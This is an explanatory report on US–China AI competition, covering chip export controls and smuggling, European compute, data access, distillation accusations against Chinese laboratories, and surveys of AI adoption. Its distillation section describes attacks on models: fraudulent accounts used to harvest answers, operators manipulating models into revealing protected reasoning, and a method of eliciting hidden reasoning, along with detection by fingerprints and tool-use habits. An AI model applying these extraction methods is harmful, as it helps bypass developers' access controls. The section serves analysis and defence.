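Few H200 chips reached China at first, in large part because of China's government. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chips then accumulated in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld further approvals.

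Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 each, a price chosen only for illustration, that would be about 96,000 chips.

The November 2026 rule deals with a different route. Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in other countries, and for about a year they could also argue that their foreign subsidiaries could buy them without a licence. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* attributes the uncertainty about subsidiaries to the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS ended that uncertainty in May 2026 with guidance that the licence requirement for these subsidiaries predated that rule.

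Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users.

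Congress may go further. On 3 December, its leaders won over the last lawmaker whose approval they needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Proposals before the Senate would also have the Commerce Department track chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) warned that the equipment measure could be delayed. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) still described the bills as moving quickly.

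### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China.

Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China combines two approaches. The first adds up alleged diversions from court cases and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scales it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect only about a quarter of smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. The second approach starts with China's black market, where reporters found dozens of sellers. It multiplies the number of sellers by their likely yearly sales and allows for chips that bypass them, which gives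 about 700,000.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing chips were outside China, the diversion estimate would fall sharply.

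Other estimates are close. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100e, but his estimate and Epoch AI's are not fully independent, because he started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Epoch AI used part of its method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Gaps like this can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, but this one is large and is consistent with the criminal cases.

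### The dispute over export controls

McGuire argues for the controls on the grounds that compute is the one input in which the United States is clearly ahead. He thinks China matches or exceeds it in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so 3 million of them would equal about 3.4 times Huawei's expected output for 2026. DeepSeek, which is well placed to know, has also repeatedly named access to compute as its main constraint.

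Jensen Huang, Nvidia's cofounder, has long argued that leaving the Chinese market harms the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country". He argues that American companies lose revenue that could pay for research, and that Chinese developers learn to write software for Huawei's chips instead. Nvidia would gain from looser rules, but his software argument is plausible because programmers' familiarity with Nvidia's tools is one of the company's main advantages over Huawei.

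Events since December 2025 weaken both positions. Beijing held back American chips even after Washington allowed them, so lifting the controls would not necessarily restore Nvidia's market. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, but China still limited imports after it was allowed to buy much better ones. A simpler explanation, from Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise in Technopolis News, is that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry. If he is right, China is accepting a chip shortage so that it can later be independent.

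Another objection is that smugglers evade the controls. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* argues that smuggling "significantly undermines" them, though it recommends stricter enforcement, not repeal. Even the highest estimate of smuggling is only about 7% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. So even if a determined laboratory can get tens of thousands of chips, the controls can still keep China's total compute far below America's.

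Chinese laboratories remain only months behind the best American models, which suggests that limited computing power has not delayed them by years. However, nobody can know how close they would be with all the chips they wanted, and a shortage may limit how many customers they can serve more than it holds back their models. US export controls on chips have changed direction repeatedly since the start of 2025, so they are a weak example of sustained strategy. The American advantage in chips already existed before the controls began, and it relied on Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories.

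Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports China's broader objection to the three bills. China has an obvious interest in defeating them, but the cost to third countries is real, since Dutch and Japanese equipment makers would lose Chinese customers under a law their own parliaments did not pass.

### European compute and American clouds

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. It forecasts that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. Europe's share would still peak at 8% in 2028 and then fall back to just above 5%, because other regions are building too. France would have 37% of the European total in 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each. The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of the projects they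 have announced, which is optimistic for sites that still need finance and a grid connection. The European figures exclude Canada, which has announced sites of 2.4 and 1.2 GW.

The EU's main public response is a plan for AI "gigafactories". In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If the chips were typical of those Nvidia is making in 2026, the five sites together would hold about 2 million H100e, or roughly one month of Nvidia's production. That would be very useful to European researchers and start-ups, but Google alone had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025.

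European companies mostly depend on American clouds, and a data centre in Portugal may belong to one of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 argues that hosting a meaningful share of compute would make foreign governments more reluctant to cut Europe off. This is plausible because a host country controls the land, the electricity and the courts. But the November 2026 rule also covers chips that have already left the United States, including changes in how a foreign data centre uses them. Washington could use the same legal method against other customers, so hosting servers in Europe protects it only partly.

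### ASML's hold on lithography

ASML is the allies' most valuable asset in the supply of compute. Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres. SMIC can still produce small features with the older machines by printing a layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors.

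ASML's machines also limit how quickly everyone else can expand. Europe 2031 assumes about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could supply chips for 390 to 430 GW of data centres between 2026 and 2031, only slightly more than the 370 GW of world capacity the paper forecasts. Shortages of memory and packaging could reduce the total further.

This gives the Netherlands influence over the United States and China, but it would be hard to use against Washington. A ban on new machines would slow the growth of TSMC and its customers over several years, while the machines already in place could keep running. An American cloud company, by contrast, could cut off a European customer in minutes. So far, Dutch controls have mostly supported American policy towards China, and the equipment bill in Congress would leave the Dutch government less freedom to set its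 own limits.

### Electricity

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the chips it tracked need more than 10 GW of power, about twice New York City's average use. Cooling and other equipment roughly double that. If world capacity reached 370 GW in 2031 and ran constantly, it would use electricity equal to about a tenth of current world generation.

China's large electricity supply partly offsets its inefficient chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e of computing, before cooling, but China has enough power to connect more of its weaker chips where an American operator would wait for better ones. Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, so China is mainly short of chips, which extra electricity can't replace. The United States and Europe are more likely to have chips waiting for a grid connection.

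Among the allies, Norway has hydropower and France has nuclear power, which helps explain their large shares of planned capacity. Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with grid connections of a gigawatt or more that developers could reuse. Large data centres still take years to build, so most of the extra capacity from a decision in 2026 would not open until 2030 or 2031.

### Exposure to a Taiwan crisis

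A war or blockade around Taiwan would threaten the production of nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks two stages at which American chip designers depend on TSMC, which makes their most advanced dies and does the packaging that joins these to memory. Without packaging, designers could not turn spare dies into finished chips.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It calculated this from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other and can therefore show how a chip shortage would affect the production of cars, appliances and machinery. The estimate covers the whole economy and all kinds of chips, so it does not mean that China would lose more AI compute.

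For AI alone, a year without new chips would probably reduce growth more in the United States than in China. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year. After a year without new chips, the world would have only 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and most of the missing chips would have gone to American companies. SMIC could continue to make chips for Huawei, though it also depends on foreign equipment and parts.

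A Taiwan crisis could halt the growth of American computing power almost immediately, but China could still take many years to catch up. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners alone held the equivalent of roughly 16 million Nvidia H100 chips. Huawei would need about 18 years to produce that much computing power at its 2026 rate. Faster Chinese production would shorten that time considerably, and the American stock would shrink as old chips failed.

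## Evidence on access to data

China is short of advanced chips, but many analysts think it has an advantage in data. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists data with talent and energy among the resources that let Chinese developers rival American ones. Analysts usually point to China's 1.4 billion people, who do much of their shopping, paying and travelling through apps, and to a state that records a great deal about them. These data give China an advantage in some products, such as facial recognition, but matter much less for language models, which learn mostly from text that developers in any country can collect.

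### Four kinds of data

Public text and code make up most of what a language model processes in pre-training. Any company can copy the open web, where English is much more common than Chinese. In Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, more than 40% of pages are in English and about 5% are in Chinese. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where outside developers cannot copy it. Even so, US and Chinese training sets have been similar in size. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion.

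Personal and government records include medical files, tax returns, payments and street video. Companies hold the data their users give them, and governments decide who may use the rest. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Personal and government records are very useful for training systems to recognise faces or read medical scans, but tax returns would do little to help a language model write software. Conversations with chatbots are more useful to developers of language models, because they show what people ask for and where a model fails. American companies probably have an advantage in collecting these conversations, since their chatbots have more users worldwide.

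Industrial data come from machines and vehicles, and the manufacturer or factory owner usually keeps them. These data contribute little to today's chatbots but matter for AI that controls equipment. China's large robot and vehicle fleets could help it develop this kind of AI.

Anyone who can open an account can obtain other models' outputs, though most leading developers forbid customers to train competing models on them. These outputs are a tiny part of a model's training data by volume, but they can be extremely valuable in post-training because developers would otherwise have to pay experts to write good answers to hard questions.

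### Chinese facial-recognition firms

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) provides the best evidence that government data can help AI companies. The paper studies Chinese facial-recognition firms that won contracts from police forces and other public security agencies. Such a contract can give a firm access to video from street cameras and sometimes to labelled photographs of residents. The firm can then use the data, or software trained on them, in commercial products, such as a system that tracks shoppers through a store.

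A government contract also brings money, reputation and political contacts. To separate the effect of the data from these benefits, the economists compared only firms that had won contracts. They classed a firm's first contract as data-rich if the local area had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident at the time, and as data-scarce otherwise. There were 387 firms with data-rich contracts and 532 with data-scarce ones. Chinese firms must register new software with the government, so the economists could count each firm's products before and after its contract.

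After one year, the firms with data-rich contracts had gained about one more commercial product than the other group. After three years the difference was 1.9 products, or 20% of their output before the contract. They had also gained 2.9 more government products, so work for the police did not crowd out commercial work. The output of the two groups had followed similar paths before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the data-rich firms were already growing faster. The result held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out firms working for governments in their home provinces, where connections might help most.

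The extra data explain only part of the firms' growth. Firms with data-scarce contracts also gained about 5.8 commercial products in three years, roughly three quarters of the gain that followed data-rich contracts. The program that sorted products by intended customer was right only about 72% of the time. Data-rich firms made more government software, so mislabelled government products could have inflated the commercial result. However, the result barely changed when the economists kept only the products that the program classified with high confidence.

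The finding may not carry over to language models. Private companies had no close substitute for police video, whereas any developer can collect public text. A system trained on street-camera video does nearly the same job in a shop, but government files are not as directly useful to a general-purpose model. A model that memorised those files might also reveal private information. The study compares Chinese firms only with one another, and it counts their products without comparing their quality with that of foreign products. It is good evidence that a state can help an AI industry by sharing data in fields where the state holds the data that matter.

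### Data rules in the three groups

China's government treats data as a factor of production, like land or labour. Guidelines from December 2022 separate the right to hold data from the rights to process it and to sell products based on it, so that an owner can sell access without giving up the data. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023, coordinates this policy. Local governments have set up dozens of exchanges where companies and public bodies can trade datasets, starting in Guiyang in 2015. The administration estimated that more than 160 billion yuan of data was traded in 2024, about a fifth of it through exchanges. These figures do not show whether AI developers bought the data or built better models with it. A 2021 law restricts what companies may do with personal data; it resembles Europe's but leaves state bodies much more freedom.

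The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data, and can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for violations. The GDPR is the one major data law with well-measured effects on firms. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared European firms with similar American ones using records from a large cloud provider, and found that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and process 15% less. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that new arrivals fell by half.

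These costs are large, but they explain little of Europe's lack of frontier models. The studies cover ordinary data processing and phone apps, mostly from before the era of large language models. The GDPR also applies to American companies when they serve Europeans, so Mistral and OpenAI face many of the same rules.

Newer European laws try to make data easier to share. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets the user of a connected machine obtain the data it generates and pass them to another company. For example, a farmer could send a tractor's records to an independent repair service. The recipient may not use the data to build a competing tractor. The EU is also setting up shared data spaces for fields such as health, farming and manufacturing, but most of the rules on using health records for research will apply only from 2029. In November 2025, the European Commission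 proposed amendments to confirm that AI developers can rely on their "legitimate interest" to train on some personal data without consent. All of these initiatives are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on AI companies, so the evidence consists of legal texts.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its main legal dispute over training data concerns copyright. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but not that it could keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled with authors for $1.5 billion (Fortune, 2026). Two days after the first ruling, another judge in the same court decided for Meta, mainly because the authors who sued had not shown that its model harmed their sales. He warned that other authors might win with better evidence. Earlier, a judge in Delaware had ruled against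 a company that used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival search tool.

These trial court decisions do not bind other judges. In practice they favour large companies, because a frontier laboratory can buy and scan millions of books or pay a large settlement, while a start-up usually cannot. No comparable study has measured whether the rulings changed the quality of AI models.

### Distillation as a source of data

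To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a large set of tasks, saves the answers, removes the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the new model's work and use the grades as rewards.

Records of a model's reasoning are especially valuable. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* explains that reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop, and that a smaller model can learn it by imitating a stronger model's intermediate steps. American companies therefore hide much of their models' raw reasoning. One way around this is to show a model a finished answer and ask it to write out reasoning that could have produced it.

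Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over the systematic and unauthorised use of another company's model, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls adversarial distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction.

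| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, Moonshot AI would have collected about 7 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of a 20-trillion-token training set. Distillation on this scale could supply a large part of the data for post-training, where a small number of good examples can make a big difference, but it could not give a model most of its general knowledge.

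### The accusations of 2026

In February, several American companies complained of distillation attacks on their models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. In April, the White House science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, also accused mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

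The argument intensified after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July. Kratsios claimed that the company had built a special platform for large-scale distillation and had copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of sanctions earlier that week, DW reports.

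In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of acquiring distilled data. They wrote that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government directed them.

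Three weeks later OpenAI reported a campaign that had begun in early July. The operators had manipulated its models into revealing protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence.

Outsiders cannot check most of these claims. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, account data and, for Moonshot AI, details that matched senior employees' public profiles. This is a reasonable way to identify a customer, but the company has not published the records. It also supports export controls and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress a poor measure of whether they work. Several companies and agencies agree on the claims, which adds some weight, but less than it seems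 to, because the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' information.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations and called distillation a neutral technique. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese compliance professional says that neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation, which might explain why American companies have lobbied rather than sued.

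### Moonshot AI's reply

Moonshot AI denied that K3 was a copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, attributed the gains to the model's design. Huang said that the world's usable training data were nearly exhausted, and that a new training method called Moon Clip made training on 20 trillion tokens as effective as training on 40 trillion. He also described a more efficient way to process long texts and a change in how the model passes information between its layers. Moonshot AI says its design changes made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2.

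Better design and distillation could both have contributed to K3's success, and the disagreement is over how much distillation added. A more efficient design makes pre-training cheaper, while distilled answers mainly improve post-training. According to 李, even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for undermining the business of frontier laboratories, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of the model's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers stressed the lack of public evidence for the distillation claim.

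### Telling the two explanations apart

Randy Xia, a Moonshot AI employee, disputed the accusation on timing, joking that his company must have set a world record if it had copied Fable and trained K3 in 15 days. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that he counted from 1 July. The public could use Fable from June, but a few weeks is still far too short to pre-train a model of K3's size. It could be long enough to add distilled data to a nearly finished model. Anthropic describes MiniMax redirecting almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The timing therefore rules out a complete copy of Fable, but not late distillation from Fable or earlier distillation from older Claude models.

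Similar habits are another clue. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models used software tools. To cancel a flight, for example, a model must call the cancellation tool, but it can choose whether to look up the booking first. The study excluded the necessary steps and measured how often each model made the same optional choices as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "thinking" version of Kimi K2 matched it 82.6% of the time, slightly more than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 (81.0%) and much more than GPT-5 (71.3%) or the ordinary version of Kimi K2 (70.2%).

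Yang and colleagues also distilled a model themselves and found that the way it used tools became more like its teacher's and less like another model's. Their method can therefore detect distillation, and the result for Kimi K2 fits Anthropic's account. The result does not prove that account, because two models could also use tools similarly if their developers trained them on the same public examples or on similar tasks. The result is also for an earlier model than K3.

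A fingerprint, meaning a recognisable pattern in a model's answers, would be stronger evidence of copying. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), researchers trained student models on 1,000 answers, some of them from a subject in which the teacher model's answers carried a fingerprint. When only 50 of the answers came from that subject, school mathematics, the student showed the pattern on 57 of 100 test questions, above the 22 needed for a match. Students trained on no such answers never showed it. An American laboratory could test a Chinese model in this way if its own model had carried a fingerprint at the time of the suspected copying. However, a real developer would mix the copied answers with far more data than the experiment used, which might weaken the pattern.

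The September advisory recommends that companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If the same alterations later appeared in a rival's model, they would also be evidence that the model was trained on those answers. But, as The Next Web notes, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

A laboratory that depends on distillation should slow down when tighter protections cut off its access. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese progress is all distillation, because it improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their protections. This is some evidence against complete dependence, but nobody outside the companies knows how well the new protections worked, and Moonshot AI could also have used answers it had collected earlier.

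The most direct test would be to train small models on data with and without Claude's answers, using both Moonshot AI's published design and an older one. If the new design produced most of the improvement without Claude's answers, Moonshot AI's explanation would be much more convincing. If most of the improvement appeared only with those answers, cutting off access to American models could slow Chinese laboratories considerably.

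## Surveys of AI use by firms and workers

By one official count, about a quarter of American businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026. A Chinese government agency put AI's "penetration" of the country's key industries at over 80%. These figures measure such different things that they can't be used to rank the two countries. Even careful surveys of a single country differ by a factor of four, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use.

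### What the official surveys ask

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. For the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The survey covers non-farm employers of every size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the businesses asked responded in the winter of 2025–26. The survey would overstate AI use if firms that like AI were more willing to respond, and understate it if their managers were busier and so responded less often.

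Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so it missed uses such as writing advertisements with a chatbot. Broader wording then raised the measured rate from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In manufacturing the rate rose by 159% (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve). Firms can't have changed their behaviour that much in a few weeks, so most of the jump must come from the wording.

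The survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026 because of a presidential order, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The 24.6% figure predates this latest change in wording, and later figures may not be comparable with it.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms every year whether they use any of a list of AI technologies, such as software that analyses text or recognises speech. In 2025, the latest year with EU-wide figures, 20% of surveyed firms did, according to its *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers and firms in farming, mining and finance. Part of the rise from 13.5% in 2024 is due to the list growing from seven technologies to eight in 2025, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by AI Council at BCCI for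 Bulgaria's chamber of commerce.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys about 39,000 businesses of all sizes and also gives them a list of AI technologies to choose from. Using its 2025 data, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *More than Just Plug & Play* that 24.3% of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 44.4% of those with 250 or more. Since most British firms are very small, the overall rate must be close to the lower figure. In the second quarter of 2025, 12.2% of businesses told Statistics Canada that they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, twice the share a year earlier.

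| Survey | Firms covered | What counts as use | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | All sizes, except farms | Any business function, past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Eurostat | Ten or more workers, most sectors | Any of eight listed technologies | 2025 | 20.0% |
| ONS, Britain | All sizes | Any of several listed technologies | 2025 | 24.3% (smallest firms) to 44.4% (largest) |
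| Statistics Canada | Businesses with employees | Producing goods or delivering services, past 12 months | Second quarter of 2025 | 12.2% |

Eurostat's minimum firm size affects comparisons with the United States less than the survey date and question do. In Willison's averages to October 2026, 23.3% of American firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 22.1% of those with 10 to 19, so leaving out the smallest firms would barely change the American rate. Canada's question closely resembles the old American one, which gave a rate of about 9% in mid-2025. Canada's rate was higher, at 12.2%, but its question covered a year of use, while the American one covered only two weeks. The two countries probably had about the same level of AI use.

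In the EU, 55% of firms with at least 250 workers used AI in 2025, compared with 40.7% in the United States more than a year later. It would be surprising if large European firms were really that far ahead. The EU survey's list of technologies probably reminds managers of uses they would otherwise forget, such as software that transcribes customers' calls.

### One economy, several adoption rates

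Large firms use AI more than small ones and employ far more people each, so the result can change several times over depending on whether a survey counts firms or workers. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with five workers each, of which 10% use AI, and ten firms with 500 workers each, of which 80% do. Then 17% of firms use AI, and those firms employ 74% of the 5,450 workers. If a quarter of the staff at those firms use AI themselves, they make up about 19% of all workers.

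| What is counted | Calculation | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | (9 + 8) / 100 | 17% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | (45 + 4,000) / 5,450 | 74% |
| Large firms only | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Workers who use AI themselves | 1,011 / 5,450 | 19% |

All four rates are correct. A newspaper that compared one country's 17% with another's 74% could report a huge lead between two identical economies.

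American data show a similar range. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls executives, implied that 78% of workers were at firms that used it. Allen attributes much of the difference to weighting and to the larger firms in the executive survey. However, when the Census Bureau's researchers weighted their results by employment, the rate rose only to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Weighting by employment thus explains about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys.

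Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions and respondents. The executive survey, which had only 1,032 responses, lists seven technologies, including robotics and data processing with machine learning, which many firms used long before ChatGPT. Allen also suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. He treats the 78% as an upper limit on workers' access to AI, which seems right.

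Surveys by consultancies often give even higher rates. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. But *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the survey reached 1,719 people in 97 countries, and that 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The results are therefore weak evidence of AI use at the average firm in any country.

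Use within firms is also often narrow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Adoption rates count a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganized its whole business around AI.

### What China's 80% counts

The Chinese figure comes from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main planning agency. *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), a 1 December report by the state news agency Xinhua, puts the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries at more than 80%. The report doesn't name the industries, define penetration, or give a sample, survey question or date of measurement, so readers can't convert the figure into a share of firms.

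For its penetration figure, the NDRC may be counting only large firms. Chinese industrial statistics often cover only firms above a minimum revenue, and in the worked example a count limited to large firms gives exactly 80%. The NDRC could also be counting processes, so that an industry scores highly once AI is present at most stages of production, even if only a few companies use it. "Penetration" may not refer to firms at all, since China's AI Plus programme also uses the word for the spread of smart devices and software agents.

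Other statements in the same report suggest that AI use is still at an early stage. Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, said that many applications had remained sample projects until recently. He expected mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, and advised education and health care to proceed steadily. If four fifths of firms in the key industries already used AI routinely, there would be less need for the more than 30 pilot bases that Xinhua describes. Such a high share is also unlikely given The Wire China's finding that Chinese adoption was well below American adoption in early 2026.

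The 80% figure is best read as a claim that AI has reached most of the industries the government considers important. Even if that is true, the share of all Chinese firms using AI could be below Europe's 20%. To allow a comparison, the NDRC would have to publish a survey question, the minimum size of the firms covered, and the share of them that answered yes.

### The spread within NATO

Eurostat's figures are much better for comparing the allies with one another, because every EU country asks the same questions. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms, 37.8% of Finnish firms and 35% of Swedish firms used AI, compared with 8.5% in Bulgaria, 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Italy was below the EU average at 16.4%, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*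 (2026). The gap between Denmark and Romania is larger than any plausible gap between the EU and the United States.

AI use is still rising quickly in the leading countries. In Denmark, 59% of firms used AI in 2026, up from 15% in 2023, according to *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), a report on official data in the Danish newspaper B.T. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rate of 83% among Finnish firms with at least 100 employees. Both countries' overall rates rose by 17 percentage points in a year, which is about twice Poland's overall rate in 2025.

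EU law can't explain much of this spread, since Danish and Romanian firms work under the same data protection and AI rules. Firm size can't either, since only 26% of Bulgarian firms with at least 250 workers used AI, less than half the EU rate for firms that large. The public's unfamiliarity with AI also seems to be only part of the reason. In Eurostat's separate survey of individuals, 22.5% of Bulgarians had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 48% of Danes. Danes were about twice as likely as Bulgarians to use it, but Danish firms were about five times as likely as Bulgarian firms to use AI, so most of the difference seems to arise inside firms.

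A high rate of AI use can depend heavily on definitions. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on an official Eurobarometer poll in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management", which includes digital systems that help managers with tasks such as scheduling staff, even if they don't involve AI. The rate is about twice Eurostat's, but most of the users described their use as limited and experimental.

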